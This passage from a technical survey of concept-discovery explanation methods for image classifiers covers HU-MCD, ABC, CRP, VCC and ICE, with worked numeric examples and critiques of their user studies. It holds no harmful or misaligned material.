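*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* builds SAM into a complete extraction method, HU-MCD. It takes its grouping and scoring from multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD), the method by Vielhaben and colleagues in which a concept can have several dimensions. Its regions differ from ACE's in almost every respect:

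| | ACE | HU-MCD |
|---|---|---|
| Source of segments | SLIC | SAM |
| Images per class | 50 | 400 |
| Segments per image | 15, 50 and 80 | Varies with the image |
| Segment size | Up to about 27% of the image | At least 1% of the image |
| Treatment of the surroundings | Grey fill | Layer masking |
| Number of clusters | 25 | Average number of segments per image |

SAM's masks can lie inside one another, so HU-MCD has to choose between a whole object, such as a car, and its parts. It uses SAM's finest division, counting only masks that cover at least 1% of the image. The resulting concepts still include some whole objects, as well as parts and pieces of background. In a 300 × 300 image, the 1% limit is 900 pixels, or a square 30 pixels wide, so an animal's eye 10 pixels wide is too small to become its own region, as it was for ACE.

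HU-MCD passes each region through the network with layer masking, but it lets the first layer process the whole photograph and starts masking after that, so that the padding doesn't erase the region's shape. ResNet50's first filters are 7 pixels wide, so a filter centred on the region's edge reaches 3 pixels past it, and the network can still detect where an object such as a tyre ends.

Those 3 pixels are a problem for background masks. A mask of the grass around a frog has a frog-shaped hole, and a thin strip of frog along the edge of the hole would reveal the animal. HU-MCD therefore takes any mask that covers more than a quarter of the image and shrinks it by the width of the filter. The rule depends only on size, so a police van that fills half the picture also loses its outer edge. The researchers call the strategy pragmatic and admit that it has flaws.

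The grouping step uses sparse subspace clustering, which groups segments whose feature vectors lie in the same low-dimensional subspace. HU-MCD automatically sets the number of clusters to the average number of segments per image, on the grounds that SAM's segments are good enough for this count to be useful.

This is less arbitrary than always using 25 clusters, but the number of segments in one image need not match the number of concepts in a class. Suppose every photograph of a van contains ten segments: five windows, two wheels, a door, the road and the sky. The method will create ten clusters for only five kinds of thing, so it has to split some kinds across clusters. If each photograph instead has three segments (a van, a road and one of many different backgrounds), using three clusters will force different backgrounds together.

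### The human study

The researchers recruited 41 people online to compare HU-MCD with ACE and MCD on ten ImageNet classes. Each question showed a test image with one region highlighted, next to five concepts from the same class, each illustrated by ten example images. Participants chose the concept they thought the region belonged to. If they were unsure, they could pick up to three concepts or none. They also marked which concepts they recognised and described those in one or two words.

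| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions matched to the right concept | 70.24% | 42.93% | 31.22% |
| Concepts that people recognised | 67.12% | 45.66% | 50.34% |
| Concepts recognised and given a unique description | 61.03% | 37.83% | 38.43% |
| Similarity of different people's descriptions of one concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

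Each person answered five questions per method, for a total of 205 answers per method. Participants answered correctly 144 times with HU-MCD, 88 times with ACE and 64 times with MCD. The differences between HU-MCD and the other two methods were statistically significant.

MCD's concepts were a little more recognisable than ACE's but harder to match. The researchers explain that MCD's concepts within a class looked much alike, so people could say what each one was but not tell them apart. People also used fairly similar words to describe different MCD concepts, which fits this explanation.

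The comparison with ACE can't show how much SAM contributed, because HU-MCD also changes the masking, clustering and scoring. The comparison with MCD is more informative, since HU-MCD and MCD share most of their clustering and scoring and differ mainly in their regions. But part of that gap may come from how the pictures looked. MCD's regions follow the coarse grid of the feature map and look like blocks, while HU-MCD's have sharp outlines. Even if both methods found the same concept, a sharply outlined wheel is easier to match with other wheels.

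For the tailed frog class, HU-MCD returned human hands as one of its concepts, which an analyst would be unlikely to think of testing. People presumably hold these small frogs to photograph them, and SAM can outline a hand as easily as a frog. HU-MCD's importance scores estimate how much the frog score depends on the hands, and they did better than those of ACE and MCD in a concept deletion test.

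### Using segments to explain other things

Several methods use similar regions but don't explain how a classifier recognises a class. *Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) explains one prediction at a time. It runs SAM on a single image and calls each mask a concept. In this report's terms the masks are only regions, because the method doesn't link a wheel in one photograph to wheels in others.

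They score the regions with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. The Shapley value of a region is the average change in the class score when the region becomes visible, taken over the different combinations of other regions that could already be visible. Take a photograph with two regions, a dog and a ball:

| Visible regions | Score for "dog" |
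|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| Ball only | 0.2 |
| Dog only | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Revealing the dog adds 0.5 if the ball is hidden and 0.7 if it is visible, so the dog's value is the average, 0.6. Revealing the ball adds 0.1 if the dog is hidden and 0.3 if it is visible, so the ball's value is 0.2. The two values sum to 0.8, the difference in the model's output between the complete image and the fully hidden one.

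Twenty regions have more than a million combinations, so Sun and colleagues sample them at random. They also train a small substitute network for each image. The network takes a list of visible regions as input and reuses the classifier's last layer. This saves a lot of computation, but the explanation is faithful only to the extent that the substitute matches the classifier.

Even with accurate masks, a method still has to choose what to put in place of a hidden region. *LCE* (2024) applies Shapley values to a network that diagnoses tumours in ultrasound images, and reports that the network classifies an entirely black image as benign with 96% probability. If it classifies an image of a real tumour as benign with 99% probability, the Shapley values of all the regions add up to only 0.03, however much the network relied on those regions.

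*DCBM* (Prasse, Knab and colleagues, 2025) uses regions to build a new classifier. The classifier is a concept bottleneck model, which scores an image on a list of concepts and computes the class from those scores alone. DCBM runs SAM 2 or another segmentation or detection model on about 50 images per class and crops the rectangle around each resulting region. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, turns the crops into feature vectors. K-means groups these vectors into 2,048 concepts, and a linear layer learns to predict the class from the concept scores.

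The explanation is faithful to the new classifier by construction, but it doesn't explain any classifier that a user already has. The new classifier is also less accurate, reaching 77.9% on ImageNet with SAM 2, compared with 83.9% for a linear layer trained directly on CLIP's features. Accuracy varied little with the source of the regions on ImageNet (77.4% to 77.9%), but it varied more on a dataset of climate-related social media images (81.8% to 87.9%).

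A classifier can respond to a concept that isn't in the image, even when the regions are clean. For a photograph of an ambulance, the second most important concept was a stethoscope, which wasn't in the picture. The classifier compares the features of the whole photograph with each concept, and CLIP represents ambulances and stethoscopes similarly. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) describes a classifier that scores each SAM segment separately and combines the scores into a prediction, so a user can trace each contribution to the prediction back to a segment.

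In *SegDiscover*, Huang, Chen and Rudin (2022) explain a collection of images, or the way an encoder (a network that turns images into feature vectors) represents it. They divide the images into superpixels, merge small or ragged ones into neighbours of similar hue, and cluster them by their feature vectors. Finally, they train a segmentation network to predict the cluster of every pixel from the whole image. This can correct the cluster assigned to a piece of wall that looked like sky when cut out. On COCO-Stuff, a dataset of everyday scenes, this last step raised the share of pixels that matched the human labels from 49.9% to 56.5%.

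The dataset labels both faces and skiers as "person", but SegDiscover put them in separate concepts. A user who evaluated SegDiscover only by its agreement with the labels would count that as a mistake.

### Starting from words

Some methods from 2026 reverse the procedure. They begin with a word or phrase and use a vision model to find where it applies, so every concept has a name from the start.

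*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) starts with phrases that the language model GPT-4o wrote for each class, such as "floppy ears" for golden retrievers. GroundedSAM then uses a detector to find what each phrase describes in the images and SAM to outline it. A concept has to appear in at least 15% of the class's images and pass a 20% threshold for how well it covers the object. This left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet. The concept vector is the average activation of 100 segments that show the concept minus the average of 100 segments that show other concepts.

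The second filter probably removes most of the background, because it measures overlap with the object. A hand holding a frog, for example, overlaps little with the frog. The hand would also need to be on GPT-4o's list in the first place. Elisha and colleagues consider it an advantage that their concepts stay close to meaningful parts of the object, but a user who wants to discover a bias needs concepts like the hand to be included.

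They repeated the matching task from the HU-MCD study with 58 people and different classes:

| | ConEx | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions matched to the right concept | 72.13% | 58.47% | 34.32% |
| Concepts that people recognised | 70.48% | 49.51% | 62.28% |

The ConEx evaluation didn't include HU-MCD. HU-MCD scored 70.24% in the earlier study and ConEx scored 72.13% in the later one, but we can't rank the two methods from these scores because ACE's score differed by more than 15 points between the studies.

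Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, do without a segmenter. They use SigLIP, which like CLIP represents images and text in a common space. For a word such as "smiling", the method works as follows:

1. It picks the 50 images in a collection that best match the word.
2. It divides each image into patches and selects those whose similarity to the word is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average. This is about 7% of the patches.
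3. It hides the selected patches. It tries up to seven fills, including black, white and blur, and keeps the one that best removes the concept according to SigLIP.
4. It runs the model on both versions of the image and records the change in its output:

$$\text{attribution} = M(x) - M(\tilde{x}),$$

where $M(x)$ is the output for the original image and $M(\tilde{x})$ the output with the concept hidden. An average over the images gives a score for the concept, which the method divides by the standard deviation so that erratic concepts rank lower.

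The method needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on models whose internal values are secret and on models that aren't classifiers. Tokas and colleagues applied it to ten captioning models. Hiding a tie made the captions less male in nine of them, and cakes were associated with female captions in seven.

The scores were tested against a reference ranking, made by hiding concepts with separate, more precise masks and measuring how far the output changed. For a ResNet-18 trained on celebrity faces, the method's ranking had a correlation of 0.62 with the reference, compared with 0.32 for TCAV. For everyday scenes, the figures were 0.32 and 0.03. The reference favours the method, since both hide a region and measure the change. GroundedSAM drew the reference masks for the everyday scenes, so that test partly measures whether two vision models agree about where things are.

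The researchers therefore ran another test, adding a coloured block to a growing share of the training images, with one colour per class, so that classifiers could rely on the block alone. A good method should then give the real concepts lower scores. Their method did so on both datasets, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 between the concept scores and the classifiers' accuracy without the block. TCAV showed no significant relationship on either dataset.

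Finding a region for a phrase is also getting easier. *SAM 3* (2025) presents a single model that takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus", an example image or both, and outlines every match. It doubled the accuracy of earlier systems at this task. Example images could help with concepts that have no name. A user could take one odd segment from ACE and use it to find similar ones, although the matches would reflect SAM 3's measure of similarity, not the classifier's.

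### Object boundaries and the network's boundaries

The main argument for these regions is that a segment containing one thing is easier to interpret than one containing parts of several things. The HU-MCD study supports this. Elisha and colleagues also found that concept vectors built from segments matched new segments better than vectors built from whole photographs did (average cosine similarity 0.68 versus 0.59). Some of that advantage is expected because the test also used segments.

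HU-MCD still groups the segments by the explained network's activations and measures concept importance from that network's weights. If SAM outlines a street lamp that the classifier ignores, the lamp may appear in the list of concepts, but it should get a low importance score. So a segmenter can produce too many concepts without doing much harm.

Patterns that cross an object's edge are harder to recover. Suppose a network has a channel that responds where a tyre touches asphalt, and the police van class gives it a large weight. The channel's activation is 5 in the full photograph, but 0 when either the tyre or the asphalt is shown alone. If SAM separates the two in every image, no group of segments contains the pattern. HU-MCD could show that its concepts leave part of the class's weights unexplained, but not what is missing. A CRAFT crop would often contain both the tyre and the asphalt.

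There is some evidence that classifiers have such patterns. Huang and colleagues ran SegDiscover with four encoders, three trained without labels and one trained to classify ImageNet. With the classifier, the segments around objects tended to be larger and to include some of the surroundings. The researchers think this happens because a label such as "zebra" applies to the whole photograph, so training links both the animal and the savannah to the class. They base this on a handful of example images, and the final training step changes the encoder, so the result only hints at how the original classifier behaves.

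A network can also represent parts of a single mask differently. If half of a jersey has the feature vector (4, 0) and the other half (0, 4), the average is (2, 2), which describes neither half. SAM's finest division helps only if it draws a boundary where the features change. Other properties have no outline. For example, Tokas and colleagues say their method can't handle lighting because there is no region to hide.

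The mismatch is likely to be worse for images unlike everyday photographs. Prasse and colleagues list the suitability of the segmentation model as one of two limits on where their method works. *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (2023) warns that people could misapply Explain Any Concept to medical images and explain a diagnosis with unrelated concepts such as cats or trains. That error would be easy to notice. A neat outline around a plausible organ would be more misleading if the network was responding to the texture of the tissue next to it.

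Users can test for a mismatch by comparing the masks with the network's own activations. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) does this for individual neurons. A segmenter draws masks for a list of words, and the method looks for the words whose masks best overlap the places where a neuron's activation falls in a chosen range. For example, if a neuron is active at 40 positions, the wheel mask covers 30 and they share 25, then together they cover 45 positions and the overlap is 25 / 45, or 0.56. The neuron is related to wheels, but 15 of its 40 active positions lie outside them. Looking at such positions in many images could show whether the network's pattern includes the road.

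## Regions chosen by the network's own activations or relevance

SLIC, a fixed grid and SAM divide an image without using the classifier. In 2026, Bianchi and colleagues published Activation-Based Concepts (ABC), which uses the classifier's activations to choose which regions to crop. They expect this to prevent both split and irrelevant concepts.

ABC may still return irrelevant concepts, because a region can activate a network strongly without affecting the class score. Some methods therefore select by relevance, an estimate of how much a region or channel contributes to a particular score.

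### How ABC chooses its crops

ABC starts with 500 images of a class, on the assumption that anything very rare among 500 images matters little. It passes each image through the network up to the last convolutional layer, then works on one image at a time:

1. It discards the channels that have no activation anywhere in the image.
2. It groups channels that are active in similar places. It does this by agglomerative clustering, which starts with each channel in its own group and keeps joining the most similar groups. It chooses the number of groups with the silhouette score, which is high when items lie close to their own group and far from the next one.
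3. It averages the channels in each group into one grid, called a cluster map. An image has between 3 and 8 of these.
4. It runs SLIC on each cluster map at three resolutions, so the boundaries follow changes in activation instead of colour.
5. It marks the top 5% of the cluster map and picks the one segment that best matches the marked area.
6. It crops the rectangle around that segment from the original photograph.

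A good match in step 5 means that the segment covers most of the marked area and contains little else. In a 224-pixel image, the top 5% is about 2,500 pixels. Three candidate segments might compare like this:

| Segment | Size in pixels | Marked pixels inside | Share of marked area covered | Share of segment that is marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 10,000 | 2,400 | 96% | 24% |
| Middle | 3,000 | 2,100 | 84% | 70% |
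| Fine | 1,000 | 950 | 38% | 95% |

The middle segment is the best compromise. Its two shares multiply to 0.59, compared with 0.23 for the coarse segment and 0.36 for the fine one.

The rule marks 5% of the map whatever the size of the object, so ABC can still split a concept. If a police van fills half the picture and activates a map almost evenly, the rule marks wherever the activation is slightly higher, and the crop may show only a door. ABC is less likely than a fixed grid to cut through a small, strong peak of activation.

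ABC also produces far fewer regions than its predecessors. It takes 3 to 8 crops per image, compared with ACE's 145 segments, so 500 images give between 1,500 and 4,000 crops.

### From crops to a short list of concepts

The crops go through the network at their native size, and NMF factorizes their averaged feature vectors. ABC tries numbers of concepts from 7 to 20. For each concept, it takes the 50 crops that contain the most of it and calculates the average cosine similarity between their feature vectors. It keeps the number of concepts for which this similarity, averaged over the concepts, is highest.

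ABC then discards any concept with an internal similarity below 0.5 and can merge concepts whose vectors have a similarity above 0.85. This left 4 to 12 concepts per class. For VGG-16's volcano class, ABC dropped a group whose pictures had little in common and merged two groups that showed clouds and smoke. Such a merger can hide a difference that affects the score, as the volcano example in the section on merged concepts showed.

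The 0.5 threshold is quite lenient. Suppose one crop has the feature vector (1, 0), which is pure stripes, and another has (1, 1.73), which is more grass than stripes. Their cosine similarity is 0.5, so a concept made of such pairs would barely pass. Bianchi and colleagues chose both thresholds by looking at the results, and they list the lack of a systematic way to choose them as a limitation.

ABC computes each final concept vector by taking the average feature vector of the concept's 50 crops and subtracting the average for 500 random images, instead of using the NMF vector. If the crops average (4, 3) and the random images average (1, 3), the concept vector is (3, 0). The second channel is zero because it is just as active in random images. An analyst can compute a vector for hand-picked photographs in the same way, so extracted and hand-picked concepts can be compared directly.

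The whole procedure takes 20 to 30 minutes per class on one graphics processor. It needs a layer that outputs feature maps, so Bianchi and colleagues have applied it to convolutional networks but not yet to vision transformers.

### What the matching game measured

In the matching game that compared ABC with CRAFT, each of the 216 participants answered 20 questions per method. They got half a point if they chose two of the three groups and one was right. They scored 94.91% with ABC and 69.33% with CRAFT. Picking one group at random would give 33%. People with experience in machine learning did no better than the others.

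Overlap among CRAFT's concepts could explain part of this gap, since only ABC's concepts had been filtered and merged. If two of the three groups in a CRAFT question looked the same, participants would average about 50% on it, whether they guessed between the two or chose both. Such overlaps in about 11 of the 20 questions would explain the whole gap if participants scored 95% on the rest. That would be a lot of overlap, so CRAFT's crops were probably also harder to interpret, but filtering and merging could account for much of ABC's lead.

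Applying the same filter and merging rule to CRAFT's concepts would have separated the two effects. The study also left out HU-MCD, and the scores from the two studies can't be compared because HU-MCD's matching task offered five concepts instead of three and used different classes.

The game doesn't test whether the network uses the concepts, and on concept deletion ABC did about as well as CRAFT.

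### A volcano classified as a traffic light

Bianchi and colleagues used ABC to investigate a photograph of a volcano that VGG-16 had classified as a traffic light. They used Visual-TCAV to measure the contribution of each concept that ABC had extracted for the traffic light class. Visual-TCAV estimates how much each channel contributed to the class score and weights these contributions by the concept vector.

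The concept that contributed most showed traffic lights hanging from cables, and its map highlighted electricity cables in the volcano picture. The second concept showed cars on a road and matched the bottom of the picture. The cable concept also contributed to "pole", the network's third most likely class. The researchers suggest that the training set may have too few volcanoes in cities, and that the network has learned to associate roads and cables with traffic lights.

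Rectangular crops were useful here because they included the cables. A SAM mask of a traffic light would probably have left them out, and an analyst might then have looked for something shaped like a lamp. It is plausible that the cables raise the traffic light score, and an analyst could test this by painting over them and checking whether the score falls.

### Strong activation and effect on the score

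Bianchi and colleagues reason that if ABC crops only the areas of high activation, it will ignore areas that the network doesn't use. But take a layer with one channel for sky and one for lamps, and a class with the weights (0, 1):

| Region | Feature vector | Contribution to the class score |
|---|---|---|
| Sky | (10, 0) | 10 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0 |
| Lamp | (0, 3) | 0 × 0 + 3 × 1 = 3 |

The sky has the stronger activation but adds nothing to the score. The two channels are active in different places, so ABC would probably give each its own cluster map and crop both regions. If the sky appears in many images, it can become an irrelevant concept that passes the similarity filter.

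In networks that end with average pooling and a linear layer, such as ResNet50 and Inception-V3, a channel with no activation in a region can't contribute to the class score from that region. For these networks, ABC could multiply each channel by its class weight before choosing the crops, as in the toy network's heatmap. VGG-16 has more layers between these channels and the score, so any method has to estimate the contributions.

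At earlier layers, even the sign of a channel's effect can depend on the other channels. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, illustrate this with two activations that feed into one unit with a ReLU. Suppose the unit computes

$$y = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2).$$

This unit outputs 0 for a region with activations (6, 8), so it passes nothing on to later layers. It outputs 3 for a region with activations (4, 1), although both activations are lower. A method that picks examples by activation would choose the first region.

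Achtibat and colleagues also compared activation with relevance in an intermediate layer of a ResNet. Across the positions of one channel, the correlation between average activation and average relevance was only 0.11. For a single strongly activating position, the correlation across images was 0.55. These figures come from one layer, but they suggest that activation is an unreliable substitute for relevance.

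*Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2023) has the same problem as ABC. It represents each channel by the image patch that produces the largest total activation in it, so it can choose patches that have no effect on the class.

### Weighting regions by gradients

CoCoX, which Akula, Wang and Zhu published in 2020, takes the class into account when it chooses regions. Akula, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *CX-ToM*, set out the procedure in detail. It uses the channel weights from *Grad-CAM* (2016):

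$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

Here $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i, j)$, $y^c$ is the score for class $c$, and $Z$ is the number of positions. The weight is large if a small increase in the channel's activations would raise the class score a lot. In the example above, the sky channel gets a weight of 0, so CoCoX would not select the sky for this class.

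CoCoX treats each channel of the last convolutional layer as a possible example of a concept and finds the region where it is active. Akula and colleagues call these regions superpixels, although they come from feature maps rather than colour. The method keeps the regions with the highest importance weights for each class, uses K-means to group them by their activations, and then uses TCAV to find the concepts that matter to each class.

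CoCoX aims to explain why a network chose one class instead of another. It looks for a fault-line, the smallest set of concepts that would change the prediction if they were added or removed. To change a prediction from goat to sheep, for example, it might add wool and remove the beard and horns. It makes these changes to the activations, so it doesn't have to generate a realistic image of a sheep.

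*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2025) describes positive and negative fault-lines as influences for and against the current class. In *CX-ToM*, however, positive fault-lines are concepts to add and negative ones are concepts to remove, so the goat's horns are a negative fault-line even though they support the prediction "goat". *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) also uses automatically extracted concepts to explain decisions between pairs of classes.

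Selecting by gradient still required human judgement. Akula and colleagues used VGG-16 to extract 57 concepts from 80 ImageNet classes. They removed noisy concepts and fault-lines by hand because they couldn't find an automatic way.

They then measured how well people could predict the network's output after studying 25 images with explanations. With 12 non-experts per group, the score was 69% for fault-lines, 50% for TCAV, 29% for Grad-CAM and 21% for no explanation. Fault-lines clearly helped, but people had already removed the bad ones, so the result doesn't measure how good the automatic selection was.

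A gradient also differs slightly from a contribution. It estimates how the output would change if an activation changed a little, so a channel can have a large gradient in an image where it isn't active. Grad-CAM accounts for this by multiplying the weights by the activations, but its heatmaps then set negative values to zero, which hides evidence against the class. The original paper offers a variant that reverses the sign of the gradients to highlight regions whose removal would increase the network's confidence in the class. A concept method that keeps only the highest positive weights will likewise miss patterns that count against a class.

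### Tracing relevance back to the image

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), the method that Achtibat and colleagues introduced, estimates contributions directly. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the score for one class and works backwards through the network. At each unit $j$, LRP divides the relevance $R_j$ among the inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

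$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j,$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of input $i$ and $z_j$ is the sum of all contributions. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, until LRP has divided the score among the pixels.

At a chosen layer, CRP keeps the relevance of one channel, sets that of all the others to zero and continues the backward pass. The resulting heatmap shows where that channel's pattern contributed to the class score.

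To show people what a channel represents, Achtibat and colleagues choose and crop examples as follows:

1. They calculate the channel's relevance for the class in every image of a dataset.
2. They rank the images by the channel's total relevance, or by its relevance at the single most relevant position, and keep the first few.
3. They crop each image to the receptive field of the strongest position, which is the part of the image that can affect the activation there.
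4. They compute a CRP heatmap for the crop, smooth it, and black out everything below 40% of its maximum.

The masked crops are only for people to look at and never go back through the network, so their black areas can't distort the result. The crops are useful because a receptive field in a late layer can cover most of the image. In one set of examples, the channel was responding to the stripes on a bird's breast, although the most striking feature was a red spot on its head. Achtibat and colleagues admit that the full images misled them too.

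Choosing examples by relevance can change what a channel seems to mean. Two channels from VGG-16 networks show the difference:

| Images with the highest activation | Images with the highest relevance |
|---|---|
| Brightly coloured cars, bananas, artichokes | Alligators, limousines, crocodiles |
| Spider webs, whiskers | Written characters |

The first channel responds to coarse patterns. An image of an ambulance activated it most, but in that image the channel accounted for 0.8% of the layer's total relevance and ranked 27th among the channels. It was most relevant in an image of an alligator, where it accounted for 5.1% and ranked second. Someone who saw only the high-activation images would probably call it a car channel and miss that the network uses it to recognise reptile skin.

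The second channel helped expose a flaw in ImageNet. The network used this channel to detect watermarks in several classes, including safes, whistles and can openers. When the researchers switched off the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark on a picture of a safe, the network could still recognise the safe, so the watermark had helped but was not essential.

CRP also revealed a real case like the smoke and cloud example. Four channels in another VGG-16 responded to buttons and keys, and their activation maps were partly similar. But the two channels for round buttons supported "remote control" and counted against "laptop", while a channel for keyboard keys did the opposite.

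In a user study with 25 people per method, participants judged whether a black border around an image had affected the prediction. With CRP, they recognised 89% of the cases in which it had and 73% of those in which it hadn't. With Grad-CAM, the next best method, the figures were 75% and 53%. Participants nevertheless rated CRP's explanations as the least clear, possibly because the explanations contained more information. Participants knew in advance which feature to look for, so the study doesn't show how well people would discover an unknown bias.

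CRP usually explains individual channels, so a concept spread over several channels appears as several sets of examples. Its relevance values also depend on the rules used to divide the score, and other methods can assign high relevance to different regions. Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations*, divided bird photographs into ten types of region and applied five heatmap methods. For correctly classified images, LRP and two other methods gave the highest average value to a type that included heads, tails and eyes. The other two each ranked a different type first. Researchers who select regions by relevance should therefore state which measure they use, and users can check whether another measure selects similar regions.

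### Segmenting the feature map

A method can also divide the whole feature map into areas with similar feature vectors, instead of cropping around peaks. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, argue that segmenting by colour chooses regions without using the features that the method later groups. VCC starts at the last chosen layer and divides each image's feature map with a version of SLIC. It then moves back to the previous layer and divides each segment further using the features there.

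The segments therefore grow with the depth of the layer, while ACE's stay about the same size. The averages for ResNet50 were:

| Layer | Width of receptive field in pixels | Segment size in VCC | Segment size in ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 4.2% of the image | 2.4% |
| 2 | 99 | 11.9% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 211 | 23.9% | 1.9% |
| 4 | 435 | 47.9% | 2.1% |

Kowal and colleagues expected this pattern because of how they designed the method, so it isn't evidence that the segments are right. The design does let VCC find patterns that cross object edges. In VGG-16's tow truck class, VCC found a "wheel on the road" concept that combined wheels and asphalt from the previous layer, much like the tyre-and-asphalt pattern that SAM's masks would split.

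The drawback is that segments in the last layer cover nearly half the image. The networks had about two concepts per class there, usually the object and its background. Earlier layers give more detail. When ResNet50 classified a tricycle as a rickshaw, VCC matched the wheels and handlebars to tricycle concepts, but it matched the folding hood and the background to rickshaw concepts from the second layer onwards.

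Boubekki and colleagues also segment by activations, using K-means on features from several layers of a classifier. In a picture of a car and a person, SLIC outlined parts of the person, while their method put the person and both wheels in one segment. The network had no class for people, and the researchers take the result as a sign that the person mattered little to it. But the person got a separate segment when the number of clusters was ten instead of five. K-means also doesn't use the class score, so the segments alone can't show which regions mattered to the network.

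Methods that segment by features still have to fill the area around each segment. VCC enlarges its segments, surrounds them with zeros, and passes them back through the network. The zeros remove information about the surroundings but can create the false edges described earlier.

*Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (Kowal, Dave and colleagues, 2024) introduces VTCD, which runs SLIC on the features of a video to produce tubelets, segments that extend through time. VTCD averages the existing features inside each tubelet and groups the averages with a variant of NMF that accepts negative values. The tubelets don't go through the network again, so they need no fill or resizing.

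They also ran a comparison that comes closer than most to isolating the choice of regions. They extracted concepts from random crops and from tubelets, ranked both sets with the same importance method, and removed the concepts in order. The numbers below summarise how well two video models performed during the removal:

| Model and order of removal | Random crops | Tubelets | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
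| Object tracking, most important first | 0.166 | 0.102 | Lower |
| Object tracking, least important first | 0.284 | 0.288 | Higher |
| Action recognition, most important first | 0.157 | 0.094 | Lower |
| Action recognition, least important first | 0.607 | 0.625 | Higher |

Tubelets did better in all four cases, and clearly better when the most important concepts were removed first. This is good evidence for choosing regions in feature space, although it comes from video transformers and may not carry over to image classifiers. For the tracking model, tubelet concepts also matched real objects more closely. The best overlapped with containers by 74%, compared with 43% for random crops.

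For VTCD, Kowal and colleagues had to tune SLIC's compactness separately for each model, and they note that compact segments make it hard to capture a concept that is spread across the picture. Averaging the features in place also keeps information from outside the segment, since a transformer can mix information from the whole video into each position. The features of a tubelet around a cup may therefore partly describe the hand about to drop it.

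## Concepts from every position of the feature map (ICE and MCD)

Invertible Concept-based Explanations (ICE), by Zhang and colleagues, and multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD), by Vielhaben and colleagues, pass the whole photograph through the network once, instead of using segments or crops. They treat the feature vector at each position of the feature map as an example of a concept. No part of the photograph has to be filled in or enlarged, so there are no false edges, and objects keep their size and shape.

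This also saves computation. For 500 images, ACE with its usual settings would need about 72,500 passes through the network, one per segment, and a grid of 16 crops per image would need 8,000. ICE needs 500, which produce 24,500 feature vectors if the feature map has 7 × 7 positions.

*Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018) had already applied NMF to a table with one row for every position in every image, and researchers still use such tables. In their ICE paper, Zhang and colleagues replace ACE's segments with positions in the feature map. Bianchi and colleagues describe ICE as a method that segments images with SLIC and pads the segments, but Zhang and colleagues' paper includes neither step.

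### How ICE decomposes a feature map

ICE usually explains one class at a time, using the last feature map before the pooling step. Suppose there are $n$ images, each with $h \times w$ positions and $c$ channels. ICE stacks all the feature vectors into one table $V$ with $n \times h \times w$ rows and $c$ columns, and NMF finds

$$V = SP + U.$$

Each row of $P$ is a concept vector, and $S$ contains the amount of each concept at each position. NMF minimizes $U$, the part that the concepts leave unexplained.

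The zebra photograph from the first section shows what this produces. Its channels respond to stripes, grass and wheels. Suppose the concept vectors are (2, 0, 0) for stripes and (0, 2, 0) for grass:

| Position | Feature vector | Amount of stripes | Amount of grass | Stripes heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (4, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Top right | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | (2, 3, 0) | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
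| Bottom right | (0, 4, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0 |

For the heatmap, ICE rescales the amounts to run from 0 to 1 and highlights only areas above 0.5, which here is just the top left quarter. The top right and bottom left together contain as many stripes as the top left, but neither is highlighted. If a user rescales each image separately, the strongest position always reaches 1, so the map highlights something even when the image barely contains the concept.

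ICE illustrates a concept with the images that have the highest average amount of it. This favours concepts that cover a large area. An image with the amounts 2, 2, 2 and 2 at its four positions ranks above one with 6, 0, 0 and 0, although the second has the strongest single example. MCD ranks images by their strongest position instead, which suits small things like lamps.

*Explaining Digital Pathology Models via Clustering Activations* (2025) uses the same kind of table for tissue images but assigns each position only to its strongest concept. The resulting map is easy to read, but it hides mixtures of concepts. In the example, it would label the bottom left as grass and omit the stripes there.

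### Exact weights for a class

In a network that ends with average pooling and a linear layer, the class score splits into a part that the concepts explain and a remainder:

$$\text{score} = \bar{s}PW + \bar{u}W + b.$$

Here $\bar{s}$ contains the average amount of each concept in the image, $\bar{u}$ is the average of the unexplained part, $W$ contains the class weights and $b$ is a constant. Each number in $PW$ is how much the score rises when the average amount of the corresponding concept rises by one.

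With the zebra weights (3, 1, −1), $PW$ is 6 for stripes and 2 for grass. The average amount of each is 1, so the score computed from the concepts is 6 + 2 = 8, the same as the network's. Unlike TCAV scores, these weights measure how much each concept affects the score, and stripes add three times as much to it as grass.

These weights are exact and hold for every image, but the concepts can leave part of a score unexplained. If one position also had a wheels activation of 4, its average over the image would be 1, and the network's score would fall to 7. The two concepts would still contribute 8, and the missing −1 would be in the $\bar{u}W$ term. The weights of different concepts are comparable only if the concept vectors have the same length, because NMF can double a vector and halve its amounts without changing $SP$.

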